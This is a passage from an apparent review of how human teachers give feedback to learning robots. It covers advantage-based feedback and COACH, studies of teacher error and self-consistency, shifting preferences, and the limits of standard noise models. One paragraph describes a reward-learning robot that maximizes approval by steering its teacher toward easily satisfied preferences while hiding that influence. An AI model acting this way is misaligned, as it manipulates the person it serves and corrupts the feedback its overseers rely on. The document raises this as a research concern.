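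### How one action can earn praise and then criticism

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than what the learner usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) = sum over all actions of π(s, a) × Q(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if it takes that action and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of the Q values in state s, weighted by the probability of each action.

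Suppose the coffee robot has two ways past the laptop. Carrying the cup over the keyboard is worth 0 and a wide detour is worth 6. If the robot takes the detour 10% of the time, V is 0.6 and the advantage of the detour is 5.4. Once it takes the detour 90% of the time, V is 5.4 and the advantage is 0.6. The teacher praises the detour less as the robot takes it more often, which MacGlashan and colleagues call diminishing returns.

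With only two actions, the better one can never receive criticism, because the average always lies between the two values. The sign of its feedback can change only if the robot has a better action available, such as a short, level route worth 10. Suppose a poor robot carries the cup over the keyboard 80% of the time, and a good one takes the short route 80% of the time. Both choose each of the other two actions 10% of the time, so V is 1.6 for the poor robot and 8.6 for the good one.

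| Action | Value | Advantage for the poor robot | Advantage for the good robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the keyboard | 0 | −1.6 | −8.6 |
| Wide detour | 6 | +4.4 | −2.6 |
| Short, level route | 10 | +8.4 | +1.4 |

A teacher used to the poor robot praises the detour, while one used to the good robot criticizes it, although its value is 6 in both cases.

Policy shaping would cancel her early approval of the detour against her later disapproval. Her measured error rate would also fall from 10% to zero if the reference policy accepted only the short route. She would be wrong about the poor robot's detours, which make up a tenth of its actions, and never wrong about the good robot, so she would seem to become more accurate although only the robot had changed.

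### How COACH learns from relative feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), uses each piece of feedback to adjust the policy directly and doesn't try to predict the next one. After an action a with feedback f, it computes

change in the policy's settings = step size × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Changing the policy's settings in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the settings in that direction, and negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions being judged more often.

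Many policies give each action a preference score and turn the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that Bradley-Terry uses. The chosen action's score then changes by step size × f × (1 − its probability), and every other action's score changes by −step size × f × its probability. If the poor robot takes the detour and receives +4.4, a step size of 0.1 raises the detour's probability from 10% to about 18%. If the good robot takes it and receives −2.6, the probability drops from 10% to about 7%. TAMER would treat the two signals as conflicting measurements of one number, but COACH needs the first to lead the robot away from the keyboard and the second to move it on to the short route.

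MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds from camera images. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program applied feedback to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier. It also applied the feedback to actions before that one, with a weight that shrank at each step back. For ordinary rewards of +1 or −1, this weight halved in about half a second. For a special reward of +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of movements at once.

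With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones. In one scenario, the trainer first taught the TAMER robot to stay still near a ball by sending many rapid rewards. When the trainer later rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward. The single reward was much smaller than the burst TAMER had learned to predict, so the predicted approval for staying fell below that for moving forward. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

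However, the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately gave the kind of feedback COACH expects. The trial therefore shows that COACH can learn from such feedback on a real robot, but not that ordinary people give it.

### How well the advantage describes people

The dog experiment is better evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy than that it follows the advantage. A dog that had taken the detour twice and took it again was doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage should have been close to zero, but people gave it −18.3 on average. If feedback followed the advantage, people would also have been hardest on the good dog, which had got worse. Their average for it was slightly milder than −18.3, though this difference could be due to chance.

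A simpler explanation also fits all three groups. People may criticize any route other than the best one, except when the learner has just improved. If so, they use a fixed standard most of the time.

COACH may work even if that is so. MacGlashan and colleagues base their proof of convergence on a weaker condition, which requires the feedback to equal Q(s, a) − v(s) on average, where v(s) can be any number that is the same for all actions in the state. The reason is that an amount b added to the feedback on every action cancels out on average:

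sum over all actions of π × b × ∇π / π = b × ∇(sum of all π) = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the slope of their sum is zero. A teacher who is equally harsh about every action therefore makes learning noisier but doesn't push it in the wrong direction. If the robot has only one decision to make, a teacher who compares every action with the best one also meets the condition, with v(s) equal to the value of the best action. COACH's success is therefore weak evidence that people have the learner's current policy in mind. But the condition does rule out persistent errors about particular actions. If the teacher can't see that the cup tilts on one route, she is too generous about that route only, and the extra praise doesn't cancel out.

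The evidence is mixed on diminishing returns, the idea that people give less feedback as a robot improves. Cobot's users gave less feedback over time, though not necessarily because they were satisfied. Sophie's teachers gave more, but Sophie was still learning.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed COACH with three kinds of feedback, based on the desired policy, the task's reward and the advantage. They found that COACH can behave sub-optimally with all three, including the kind it was designed for. They also proved that their variant, E-COACH, converges for each, which is useful to a designer who doesn't know which kind a particular teacher will give.

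Other researchers have largely accepted the advantage reading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) builds an algorithm on it, and *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) lists it as the main alternative to TAMER's fixed standard. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents policy dependence as an established result. All three cite MacGlashan and colleagues for the claim, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from the dog experiment.

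### What people do when the robot makes an error

A robot's performance can also change what kind of feedback people give. After their cup study, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) examined this in an online experiment with 62 people, reported in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*. Each participant watched six 20-second videos of a robot arm making a salad. In two, the arm added an ingredient correctly. In the other four, it poured from an empty cup, failed to grip the tomatoes, spilled onions beside the bowl or added dishwasher pods.

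Participants marked the part of each video that their feedback referred to. Thirty-two of them had to choose between giving a good-or-bad judgement and giving an instruction such as "move left". The other 30 typed whatever feedback they liked. Afterwards, everyone rated how badly the robot had done, and the study used these ratings to measure severity.

| | Fixed choices (32 people) | Free text (30 people) |
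|---|---|---|
| Part of the video marked | shorter after errors; shorter still after severe ones | slightly shorter after errors; no clear link with severity |
| Content | more instructions after errors, more judgements after successes | longer comments after errors; weak link with severity |
| Time spent | longer after errors; weak link with severity | no clear difference |

Even the significant correlations with severity were modest. The strongest was −0.29, for the length of the marked segment in the first group. The switch between judgements and instructions partly follows from the options available, since people have little instruction to give a robot that has just added lettuce correctly.

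The severity of an error isn't all that affects people's feedback. Participants rated the error with the pods as the worst, yet they used plain "bad" judgements for it more often than for the other errors. One participant explained that the robot seemed to lack a concept more than a movement, which is hard to teach with a series of movement commands. When the robot missed the tomatoes, a few people in the free-text group encouraged it, one with "you'll get it next time". A program that scored this comment by its tone would count it as praise for a failed grasp.

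The videos appeared in varying order and the robot never improved, so Huang and colleagues measured reactions to single errors rather than to a history of performance. Their results still suggest how feedback could change during real training even if the teacher's standard stayed the same. As errors became rarer, the teacher would give fewer instructions and more general approval, so a robot that learns mainly from instructions would have less and less to learn from.

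### Stricter supervision of a competent robot

Longer exposure to a good or a bad robot changed which mistakes people made. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. They could take hold of the arm and guide it elsewhere whenever they thought it necessary. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, the robot followed a script, and everyone received the full payment.

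For half the participants, the robot was on course to succeed in 16 of its 64 attempts, and for the other half in 48. The researchers also varied how it moved. Some robots took the short, efficient path, some exaggerated their movements so that people could recognize the target early (legible motion), and some moved towards the wrong holes at first.

People stepped in earlier and overlooked fewer failures when the robot was competent. The researchers had expected the reverse, because they thought people would trust a competent robot.

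| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people "corrected" anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of the path left at the correction, legible motion | 4% | 16% |
| Share of the path left at the correction, efficient motion | 5% | 14% |

The style of movement had no significant effect on the accuracy of corrections. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, while they give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against tiredness as an explanation, even though people with the incompetent robot had three times as many failures to correct by hand. Nor were people simply acting on the robot's odds of failure, since a supervisor who knows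 that three in four attempts will fail should step in more readily.

A single error rate would hide these differences. With the incompetent robot, the table implies about 5.4 missed failures and 0.3 needless corrections in 64 attempts, an error rate of 9%. With the competent robot, it implies about 0.5 missed failures and 4.7 needless corrections, or 8%. A designer who set C to 0.91 would be nearly right about how often each group erred but would misunderstand which errors each tended to make.

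The difference matters for robots that treat silence as approval. Wang and colleagues advise against relying on silence when the robot is competent. They report that 7.1% of the competent robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with 4.1% for the incompetent one. These figures don't seem to match the table, which implies about 1% for the competent robot and 26% for the incompetent one. If the table is right, silence is least reliable early in training, when the robot still fails often.

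The advantage explains part of the pattern. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, a failure has an advantage of −0.25 for the incompetent robot and −0.75 for the competent one, so people should object less strongly when the incompetent robot fails. It doesn't explain the needless corrections, because a success has a positive advantage for both robots. Those probably happened because people stepped in before they could see where the arm was going. People also varied widely around the averages. Each participant saw only one level of competence, so the study compares supervisors of different robots and doesn't follow anyone whose robot improved.

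### When the teacher's picture of the robot is out of date

A teacher can't observe a robot's policy directly, so she has to infer it from what the robot does. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them the robot learned nothing, but scripted gaze and movements made it look responsive, so teachers still exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing. Conversely, a robot can learn steadily without its teacher noticing until the change is large.

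The teacher may also have an outdated idea of what the robot knows because someone else has taught it. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, describe a family that teaches a robot to set the table. One person shows it where the cutlery goes, and another corrects the position of the mug. The first person then returns and teaches the mug's position again. That person still wants the table set the same way, but the lesson no longer helps because the robot has already been taught it.

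With COACH, a teacher who has an outdated view of the robot's skill could make its behavior worse. A teacher who still thinks of the coffee robot as a beginner would give its detour +4.4, when the right feedback for its current skill is −2.6. COACH would then make the detour more likely again.

### A new criterion or a moving standard

In the experiments with the dog and the coloured shapes, the researchers set a fixed goal, so people who judged the same behaviour differently probably wanted the same result but differed in what they expected of the learner. This kind of moving standard is part of how a person teaches, whereas a criterion shift is a change in the result the person wants.

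Participant P6 in the cup study became stricter to make the robot faster. Speed may have been part of P6's goal from the start, or P6 may have begun to care about it only once the robot could catch. The labels alone may look the same in both cases.

Comparisons could distinguish a moving standard from a new criterion. In the coffee example, the teacher's feedback on the detour changes from +4.4 to −2.6, but she rates the short route 4 points higher than the detour whichever robot she is watching. If only her standard has moved, she should choose the short route both early and late in training. If she starts to choose the detour, perhaps because it keeps the cup further from people, her criterion has shifted. Another test would be to return the robot to its old, clumsy policy for a while. Her feedback should become lenient again if only her standard had moved, but a new criterion should remain.

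None of these studies included either test. The button study comes closest to separating the two because its robot did not improve, but a teacher's standard could still have changed if it depended on their impression of the robot.

When only a person's standard has changed, her old comparisons remain valid, and the robot needs to reinterpret only her old labels, taking into account how well it was performing when she gave them. The robot should discount her older feedback after a criterion shift, but not in this case.

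## Teachers who work out what they want while teaching

Some teachers begin without knowing exactly what they want, unlike a teacher whose standard rises with the robot's skill but who wants the same result throughout. Someone who has never had a robot carry coffee past her guests may have no opinion about how close the cup can come to a person's arm until she sees it happen. She may then judge the same route differently, although her first judgment wasn't a mistake. The clearest measurements of this process come from studies of people labelling documents. Robot researchers have modelled it more often than they have measured it.

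### Concept evolution in people who label documents

Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this process concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. They studied people who label items such as emails or web pages to teach a program a category. For example, a person labeling pages as travel-related or not will accept a list of flights at once. But she has to decide whether a page about travel insurance counts, and may then realize that her decision contradicts her earlier labels.

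To find out how common this is, the researchers had nine machine-learning experts label the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. Their labels were 81.7% consistent on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points between people (Amershi, 2016, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*). Six of the nine changed their labels significantly.

The significance test compares the number of label changes in each direction, which should roughly balance if people only slip. Someone with average consistency changed about 37 of the 200 labels. With only two labels to choose from, at least 25 of those changes would have had to go the same way for the result to be significant. Six of the experts therefore probably redrew the boundary of the category, since slips alone would rarely produce such an imbalance. The button study lacked a matched test of this kind. This test would still miss someone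 who moved as many pages into the category as out of it, so six may be an undercount.

The four-week gap between sessions makes it unclear when the changes happened. An expert may have refined the concept while labelling, or may have settled on a boundary in the first session and forgotten it by the second. The experts were labelling web pages, which don't improve as a learning robot can. This rules out the possibility that they changed their criteria because they came to expect more, an explanation that complicates the robot studies.

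### Tools for revising earlier labels

With an ordinary labelling tool, people sort each item into one of two piles. Kulesza and colleagues built a tool for structured labelling, which let people divide each pile into named groups and later move, merge or split them. In Amershi's example, a person collecting pages about cats can keep pages about lions in their own group while she is undecided. If she concludes that lions don't count, she moves the group and corrects all its labels at once. An assisted version of the tool also recommended groups and showed similar items.

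People revised significantly more labels and labelled more consistently with structured labelling than with the ordinary tool (p < 0.04 for both), and they preferred it. The revisions seem to have brought old labels into line with what people had since decided, which suggests that frequent reversals don't always mean noise or an unreliable teacher. The group names also reminded people of earlier decisions, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain in consistency came from revising.

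A robot's movement is harder to revisit than a web page because it is over in seconds. In *Improving through Interaction* (2026), people taught robots by ranking three trajectories at a time. A pilot study had shown that participants needed to refer back to trajectories they had already seen, so the researchers added a "Favorite" box where people could keep one that matched their preferences well. A teacher using this box may notice that her old favourite no longer appeals to her, but that doesn't by itself correct her earlier rankings.

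### Why robot studies rarely catch a change of mind

Few studies of robot teaching have measured how many people change what they want after watching the robot. One reason is that researchers often set the goal themselves so they can score the result. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people guided a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. The experimenters told them four objectives, such as keeping the mug upright and staying away from electronics, and repeated them before each condition. If a participant had stopped caring about the electronics, the change would have looked like worse guidance.

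In a study from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people watched the robot's current trajectory next to a goal trajectory and typed corrections. They revised their instructions at each stage, but the goal stayed on the screen, so these revisions corrected the robot and aren't evidence that people changed what they wanted.

*Distill* (2026) describes a system of the same name that tries to work out what people really want from their instructions to a robot. In its study, set in a simulated hospital, one group had to make sure that the patient got ibuprofen and the ICU doctor got an X-ray file, while the other group chose their own outcomes. The first group could serve as a baseline, because their goal was fixed and any change they made to the outcome must come from a misunderstanding or poor wording. If the second group changed the outcome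 more often, the difference would be a rough estimate of how many people changed their minds. The estimate would apply only to the group as a whole, because each person took part in one version and did a single task.

Researchers can also look for changes by repeating questions. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), each person answered the same 25 questions about robot navigation three times, once in virtual reality and once on each of two flat displays. A person who changed an answer may have reconsidered, made a mistake, or seen something in virtual reality that the flat display didn't show. Each person used the interfaces in random order, so the researchers could separate the average effect of the interface from that of repetition, but they couldn't tell from the answers alone why a particular person changed one.

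In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), people try out robot behaviours to learn what they prefer, so discovery is an expected part of teaching. But exploring options is different from reversing a choice that the robot has already learned from.

Over longer periods, both the person and the situation change. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a navigation robot for several weeks. One participant took action after 60% of her 10 obstacle alerts in the first week and 57% of her 47 in the third. The researchers suggest she became more selective about when to intervene, but her rate hardly changed. Alerts were also more frequent in dense crowds, like those in her third week, so the numbers may reflect the crowd more than any change in what she wanted from the robot.

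The remaining evidence is a few individual cases, such as P6 in the cup study and the person in the can-moving study who stopped worrying about fallen cans once he had seen the robot pick one up. Both described the change in an interview, so the researchers could tell it from a slip. To measure how common such changes are, researchers would have to let people choose their own goal, ask them to state it before and after teaching, and repeat some clips within each session to estimate how often people slip.

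### A demonstrator who is still learning

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, model a person who shows a robot how to do a task while she is still finding out how the task works or what she enjoys. Two functions describe her:

current policy = F(w)

new w = L(w, what just happened)

Here w stands for what she currently believes. In Giles and Chan's simulations, it is a table of estimated values for each action in each state, all starting at zero. She chooses actions by the same exponential formula as in the Bradley-Terry model, then moves her estimates towards the rewards she received. Her reward function never changes, but a robot watching her sees her behaviour keep changing as she learns more about it.

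To infer the teacher's reward function, the robot considers every candidate. For each one, it calculates what a teacher still learning that reward function would have believed before each demonstration, and how probable her actions would have been given those beliefs.

The simplest example amounts to a machine with two buttons. Button A normally gives an apple and button B a banana, but with probability ε the machine swaps them. The robot watches the person press twice and tries to infer which fruit she prefers. Suppose the fruit she likes is worth 1 to her and the other −1, β is 1, and after one try her estimate for a button equals the reward it gave her.

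A learner's first press is random, so the robot can't learn her preference from it. Say she presses A and gets an apple. If she likes apples, A is now worth 1 to her and B is still worth 0, so she presses A again with probability e / (e + 1), or 0.73. If she prefers bananas, A is now worth −1 and she presses it again with probability 0.27. The same reasoning applies if she gets a banana. Either way, the robot can guess her preference correctly 73% of the time by checking whether she repeats her choice.

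An expert who knows the machine judges A and B by their average value to her instead. If she likes apples, the averages are 1 − 2ε for A and −(1 − 2ε) for B. Both of her presses therefore favour A, but less strongly as swaps become more common.

| Probability of a swap | Correct guesses after watching an expert | Correct guesses after watching a learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 73% | 73% |
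| 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 73% |

When swaps happen half the time, the buttons are equivalent, so the expert has no reason to prefer either. The learner doesn't know this and still reacts to the fruit she got. Giles and Chan measure information rather than correct guesses, but they also find that the expert reveals more when swaps are rare and the learner reveals more when they are common.

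A robot can draw the wrong conclusion if it assumes that a person already knows what she likes when she is still finding out. Suppose she presses a machine's apple button, but the machine gives her a banana instead. She loves it, so she presses the same button again. The robot counts both presses as evidence that she likes apples.

In a larger simulation, the demonstrator moved around a five-by-five grid with a hole and two reward squares, each worth 0 to 4. That gives 25 possible reward functions, so the robot gave the true one a probability of 4% before seeing any demonstrations. After 181 demonstrations by a learner, a robot that assumed a stationary expert had raised that probability only slightly. The earliest demonstrations misled it most, and it did better as the learner's behaviour settled. A robot that mistook an expert for a learner also stayed close to 4%.

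The robot didn't need an exact model of how the person learned. Giles and Chan varied a setting, λ, that determines whether the person judges an action mostly by her estimate of the situation it led to (λ = 0) or by all the rewards that followed (λ = 1). When the person's true λ was 0.5, the robot gave the correct reward a probability of at least 20% if it assumed any λ from 0 to 0.8.

In another test, the researchers constructed four reward functions that make an expert behave in exactly the same way. Her demonstrations could therefore never show which one was correct, but the behavior of a learner with β at 5 eventually did. A learner's reactions also reveal how she feels about the worse outcomes she runs into, while an expert shows only what she thinks is best. On the grid, however, learners revealed more than experts when β was 2 but less when it was 10.

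These demonstrators were all simulated, and Giles and Chan leave open whether people learn this way. The demonstrators also taught by performing the task rather than by judging a robot's attempts, though the idea could carry over to judgements. If the coffee teacher praises the short route until the cup nearly hits a guest's arm and criticizes it from then on, a robot that recorded the near miss could treat both the praise and the criticism as evidence of how much she cares about her guests.

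### Preferences that switch with the traffic

Bıyık models people whose preferences depend on how others behave. A driver may care more about getting ahead after another car has cut in front of her. In his model she has several modes, such as calm and hurried. Each mode has its own reward weights, and within a mode she chooses between trajectories by the usual exponential formula. A second set of weights determines how her latest experience moves her between modes:

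P(next mode is m′) ∝ G(m, m′) × exp(U(m′, last trajectory))

G is the designer's estimate of how readily people move from mode m to mode m′. U measures how well mode m′ would have served the teacher in the trajectory she has just experienced. Bıyık refers to the two sets of weights together as the teacher's reward dynamics.

Suppose G gives a calm driver a probability of 0.8 of staying calm and 0.2 of becoming hurried. Another car cuts in, and U is now 1 for the hurried mode and 0 for the calm one. The terms are 0.8 × 1 for calm and 0.2 × 2.72 for hurried, so the probability that she becomes hurried rises from 20% to about 40%.

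Separate pairs of short clips would hide such a switch, so Bıyık asks questions in sequence. The person watches an opening clip, chooses between two continuations of it, and then chooses between two continuations of the one she picked.

In simulations, the method recovered the weights of both modes, and was faster for the mode the simulated user was in more often. Bıyık then tested it on ten people, learning two sets of weights for each. The participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they would like to ride in simulated cars that followed the learned weights, altered versions of them, or random weights. They rated the cars with the learned weights significantly higher.

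However, the two modes were nearly the same. For each person, the average rewards under the two sets of weights differed by only 6 to 12%, and the ratings didn't depend significantly on the mode. Bıyık therefore calls the results inconclusive on whether people change their preferences in response to other drivers. He points out that he had restricted the weights to legal driving, which left little room for the modes to differ, and that a simulation may not make anyone angry. The ratings also don't show that people needed two modes, because none of the cars followed a single-mode model.

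Even a clear difference between the modes would have shown a preference that depends on context, not a change of mind. In the version that Bıyık implemented, G makes all switches equally likely, so the next mode depends only on the last trajectory. Every new sequence also begins with a clip that resets the mode. If the driver meets the same traffic again, the model therefore predicts the same preferences as before, however many questions she has answered, whereas a person who had changed her mind would answer differently.

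One teacher might want the coffee robot to take the short route when she is alone and the wide one when guests are at the table. She follows a single rule, which the robot can learn if it records whether guests are present. Another teacher might decide after a near miss that the short route is never acceptable, and reject it even when she is alone. To tell the two apart, the robot has to try the short route again when the teacher is alone. As with Cobot's roll calls, it must also have recorded whether guests were present before.

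### When the robot changes what the person wants

Teachers learn partly from what the robot does, so the robot can influence what they come to want. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, give the example of a person who steers a robot towards one goal and switches to another after realizing that it is easier to reach. They use θ for whatever she is still learning about, which can be her goal, her preferences or the robot's physics, and let it change with experience:

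next θ = f(first θ, everything she has seen, everything she has done)

Tian and colleagues fit f to recordings of people who are still learning, so they don't have to assume a particular way of learning. They look for the f and the starting θ that make the recorded actions most probable. The robot can then include θ in its plans and choose actions that change θ to increase the robot's reward.

They tested influence on preferences and goals only with simulated people. In the study with real participants, a robot arm changed what people knew about it, helping them become better at operating it by remote control.

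A reward-learning robot that influences its teacher can show her good options she hadn't thought of. But if it plans to maximize her approval, it could also lead her towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, for instance by never letting her see how level a cup can stay. Her feedback might then become very consistent, and nothing in it would reveal the robot's influence.

### Forgetting, modelling or asking

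The simplest way to handle a change in what a teacher wants is to give old feedback less weight, so that outdated judgements don't override new ones. This doesn't require the robot to model why the teacher changed, and it suits someone who has changed her mind permanently. But if her preferences depend on context, the robot will forget what she prefers in light traffic whenever traffic is heavy, and have to learn it again when the road clears.

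Giles and Chan's results give mixed evidence on whether to discard early feedback. They see the poor inferences from the earliest demonstrations as a reason to let people practise before researchers record anything. Yet for one type of simulated learner, those demonstrations were also the most informative ones for a robot that modelled the learning, because it is easier to work out which experience caused a change when there have been only a few. Early data therefore do the most harm when a robot misinterprets them, but discarding them would remove the most useful data for a robot that could interpret them correctly.

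Modelling the change uses all the data, but the designer has to know what kind of change to expect. Assuming that everyone is learning did about as badly with experts as the opposite assumption did with learners, so it isn't a safe default. The models described above also rely on causes the robot could have recorded, such as rewards, traffic or its own movements. If the coffee teacher becomes stricter because a friend has told her about a burn, the data won't include the cause. A designer can also build a model of changing preferences and then find hardly any change to fit it to, as happened with Bıyık's ten drivers.

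Asking the teacher to revise earlier judgements has the most direct evidence from real people, although they were labelling documents. It also lets her say whether an old label was a mistake or a judgement she no longer agrees with. Revising labels takes time, but grouping them could reduce the work. A robot might collect all the clips in which the cup passes close to someone's arm and ask whether she still approves of them. One answer could then correct dozens of labels, much as moving the lion group does in the cat example.

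Revising earlier answers can introduce new errors. A teacher who revises while guests are at the table may overturn judgements that were right for the evenings she spends alone, so the robot should show her the original situation along with the movement. Revising also won't correct a persistent error, because she would repeat it. People may be less willing to go back over robot clips than they were to go back over web pages, since each clip takes several seconds to watch, but this has not been tested.

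## What the cases share and where the standard noise model fails

In most of the studies of human teachers, people's judgements differed from the researchers' standard, and in several, people changed their own standards. The table compares the main figures. The people in the last row labelled web pages instead of teaching a robot.

| Study | People | Feedback | Yardstick | Measured figure | Did the criterion move? |
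|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Cederborg and colleagues | 26 | good or bad | score of the trained program | 462 and 413 points, against 444 and 372 with an oracle | not tested |
| Grid missions, Wang and colleagues (2020) | online workers | good or bad | best policy for a translated formula | 32.7% wrong | not tested |
| Cup catching, Huang and colleagues | 22 | good or bad | trained policy | no average accuracy given | one person said so |
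| Button pressing, Yu and colleagues | 90 | good or bad, or 0 to 10 | own earlier judgement | same label 76.3% of the time | average changed significantly for 42 people |
| Sorting by weight, Koert and colleagues | 20 | advice and ratings | none for errors | inputs about the box fell from 29 to 21 | beliefs changed, the goal did not |
| Moving cans, *FARPLS* | 42 | comparisons | own earlier answer | same answer 79% or 89% of the time | one person said so |
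| Backflips, Cheng and colleagues | 5 | comparisons | hand-written reward | nearly 40% wrong | not tested |
| Virtual dog, MacGlashan and colleagues | not stated | −50 to 50 | same step after different histories | mean of 9.8 or −18.3 | standard depended on the dog's past |
| Coloured shapes, Wang and colleagues (2025) | 60 | physical corrections | scripted outcome | about 8% or 9% wrong | standard differed with the robot's competence |
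| Cobot, Isbell and colleagues | 254 | reward or punish | none | no error rate | suspected, not measured |
| Web pages, Kulesza and colleagues | 9 | category labels | own labels four weeks earlier | same label 81.7% of the time | yes, for six people |

### Why there is no single human error rate

An average of these percentages would mean very little, because the 32.7% and 40% measure how often people departed from a standard that researchers wrote down, while the 76.3%, 79% and 81.7% measure how often people gave the same answer twice. If slips alone explained the changed answers, the last three would correspond to flip rates of about 14%, 12% and 10%. These similar rates leave out every mistake that a person makes both times.

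The figures also depend on the tasks. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose an easy task, while Koert and colleagues designed theirs to mislead people.

None of these studies reports an error rate and a self-agreement rate for the same judgements, although the two together would say much more than either alone. Take an invented teacher who departs from the reference on 33% of her judgements and flips her answer 14% of the time. If x is the share of items on which her settled opinion is the wrong one,

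x × 0.86 + (1 − x) × 0.14 = 0.33

which gives x = 0.26. If her errors were independent, the majority of nine labels would be right on 86% of the items. For this teacher it is right on 73%, and no number of labels will raise that above 74%.

### One mistake counted five times

Suppose the coffee robot's teacher can't see the cup tilt behind the laptop, so she approves of that route five times. With C at 0.7, policy shaping gives the wrong label a probability of

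0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.168 / 0.170 = 0.986

The formula counts one mistake, caused by one blocked view, as five pieces of evidence.

A designer could allow for this with one extra number. Let r be the probability that the teacher settles on an answer once and then repeats it. The probability of n approvals in a row becomes

rC + (1 − r)Cⁿ if the action is good

r(1 − C) + (1 − r)(1 − C)ⁿ if it is bad

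Even if r, the chance that the teacher is repeating a single judgement, is only 0.1, five approvals give a probability of 0.87 that the action is good, instead of 0.986. That probability peaks at 0.88 after four approvals and falls to 0.76 after ten. It falls because a long unanimous run suggests that the teacher is repeating herself. If her judgements were independent and 70% correct, she would approve of a good action ten times in a row only 3% of the time. The designer would still have to choose r, and the studies covered here offer little help with that.

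The harm from this false confidence depends on what other information the robot has. In the Pac-Man experiment, Cederborg and colleagues made the probability of a move, before any feedback, proportional to exp(Q/1.5), where Q is the program's own estimate of the move's value. If a teacher had approved of a wrong move five times and disapproved of the right one five times, her feedback would favour the wrong move by 69 to 1. A difference of 6.4 points in Q in favour of the right move would cancel that, and a single food pellet is worth 10 points. With fifty repeats of each judgement, the difference would have to be about 64 points. A robot that learns its reward only from the teacher has no separate estimate to offset even five repeats.

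### Twenty approvals and ten disapprovals

Now suppose the teacher approved of a fast route 20 times while the robot was still spilling coffee. Then she began to expect a level cup and disapproved of the same route ten times. The running total is Δ = 10, and

0.7¹⁰ / (0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰) = 0.9998

After ten clear objections, the robot still assigns a probability of over 99.9% to her liking the route. She would have to object 21 times in total before the formula favoured her new opinion. The formula counts feedback separately for each action in each state, so if her new criterion affected one action in each of 12 states, she would have to object 252 times.

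With a forgetting window, the learner uses only the most recent labels. The table applies windows of different lengths to the same example. The last column shows how much forgetting hurts the learner when the teacher hasn't changed her criterion and her labels are independent and 70% correct.

| Labels the learner uses | Probability given to the old opinion | Objections needed to reverse it | Chance of favouring the wrong answer if nothing changed |
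|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 99.98% | 21 | 0.6% |
| Last 20 | 50% | 11 | 1.7% |
| Last 10 | 0.02% | 6 | 4.7% |
| Last 5 | 1.4% | 3 | 16% |

A window of ten labels reacts more than three times as fast as the full history, but is about seven times as likely to favour the wrong answer. Discounting old labels gradually involves a similar trade-off. If each new label reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth, the robot's estimate reverses after about six objections, but the running total can never exceed 10, however long a teacher with a stable criterion keeps approving.

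A window doesn't correct persistent errors, because the teacher keeps refilling it with the same wrong label. The designer also has to decide which labels the window counts. If it covers the last 100 labels of any kind, the robot forgets all it learned about situations that rarely come up. If it covers the last ten labels for each action in each state, a rare situation may keep labels from before the change for a long time.

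A learner could partly avoid this problem by checking for evidence of a change before it forgets anything. If the teacher still liked the fast route and each label was 70% reliable, the probability of ten objections in a row would be 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. The order of the labels is strong evidence that something has changed. This test can't show what changed, because a teacher who had moved to a chair with a worse view would produce the same run of objections.

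Some older methods let feedback fade, though for other reasons. Griffith and colleagues mention reward-shaping methods with a drift parameter that allows for people giving less feedback over time, not for changes in what they approve of. Action Biasing, one of the rival methods they tested, adds the feedback to the robot's own values with a weight that rises with each new judgement and otherwise slowly decays. As the weight decays, the robot relies more on its own values, but the stored judgements don't expire, so a new objection also raises the weight of old approvals.

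A little evidence from outside simulation suggests that such changes matter. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* reports that a 2011 method that used a trainer's feedback directly as the reward learned useful policies when the feedback was consistent, but worse ones when it became less stationary.

### How much error simulated learners tolerate

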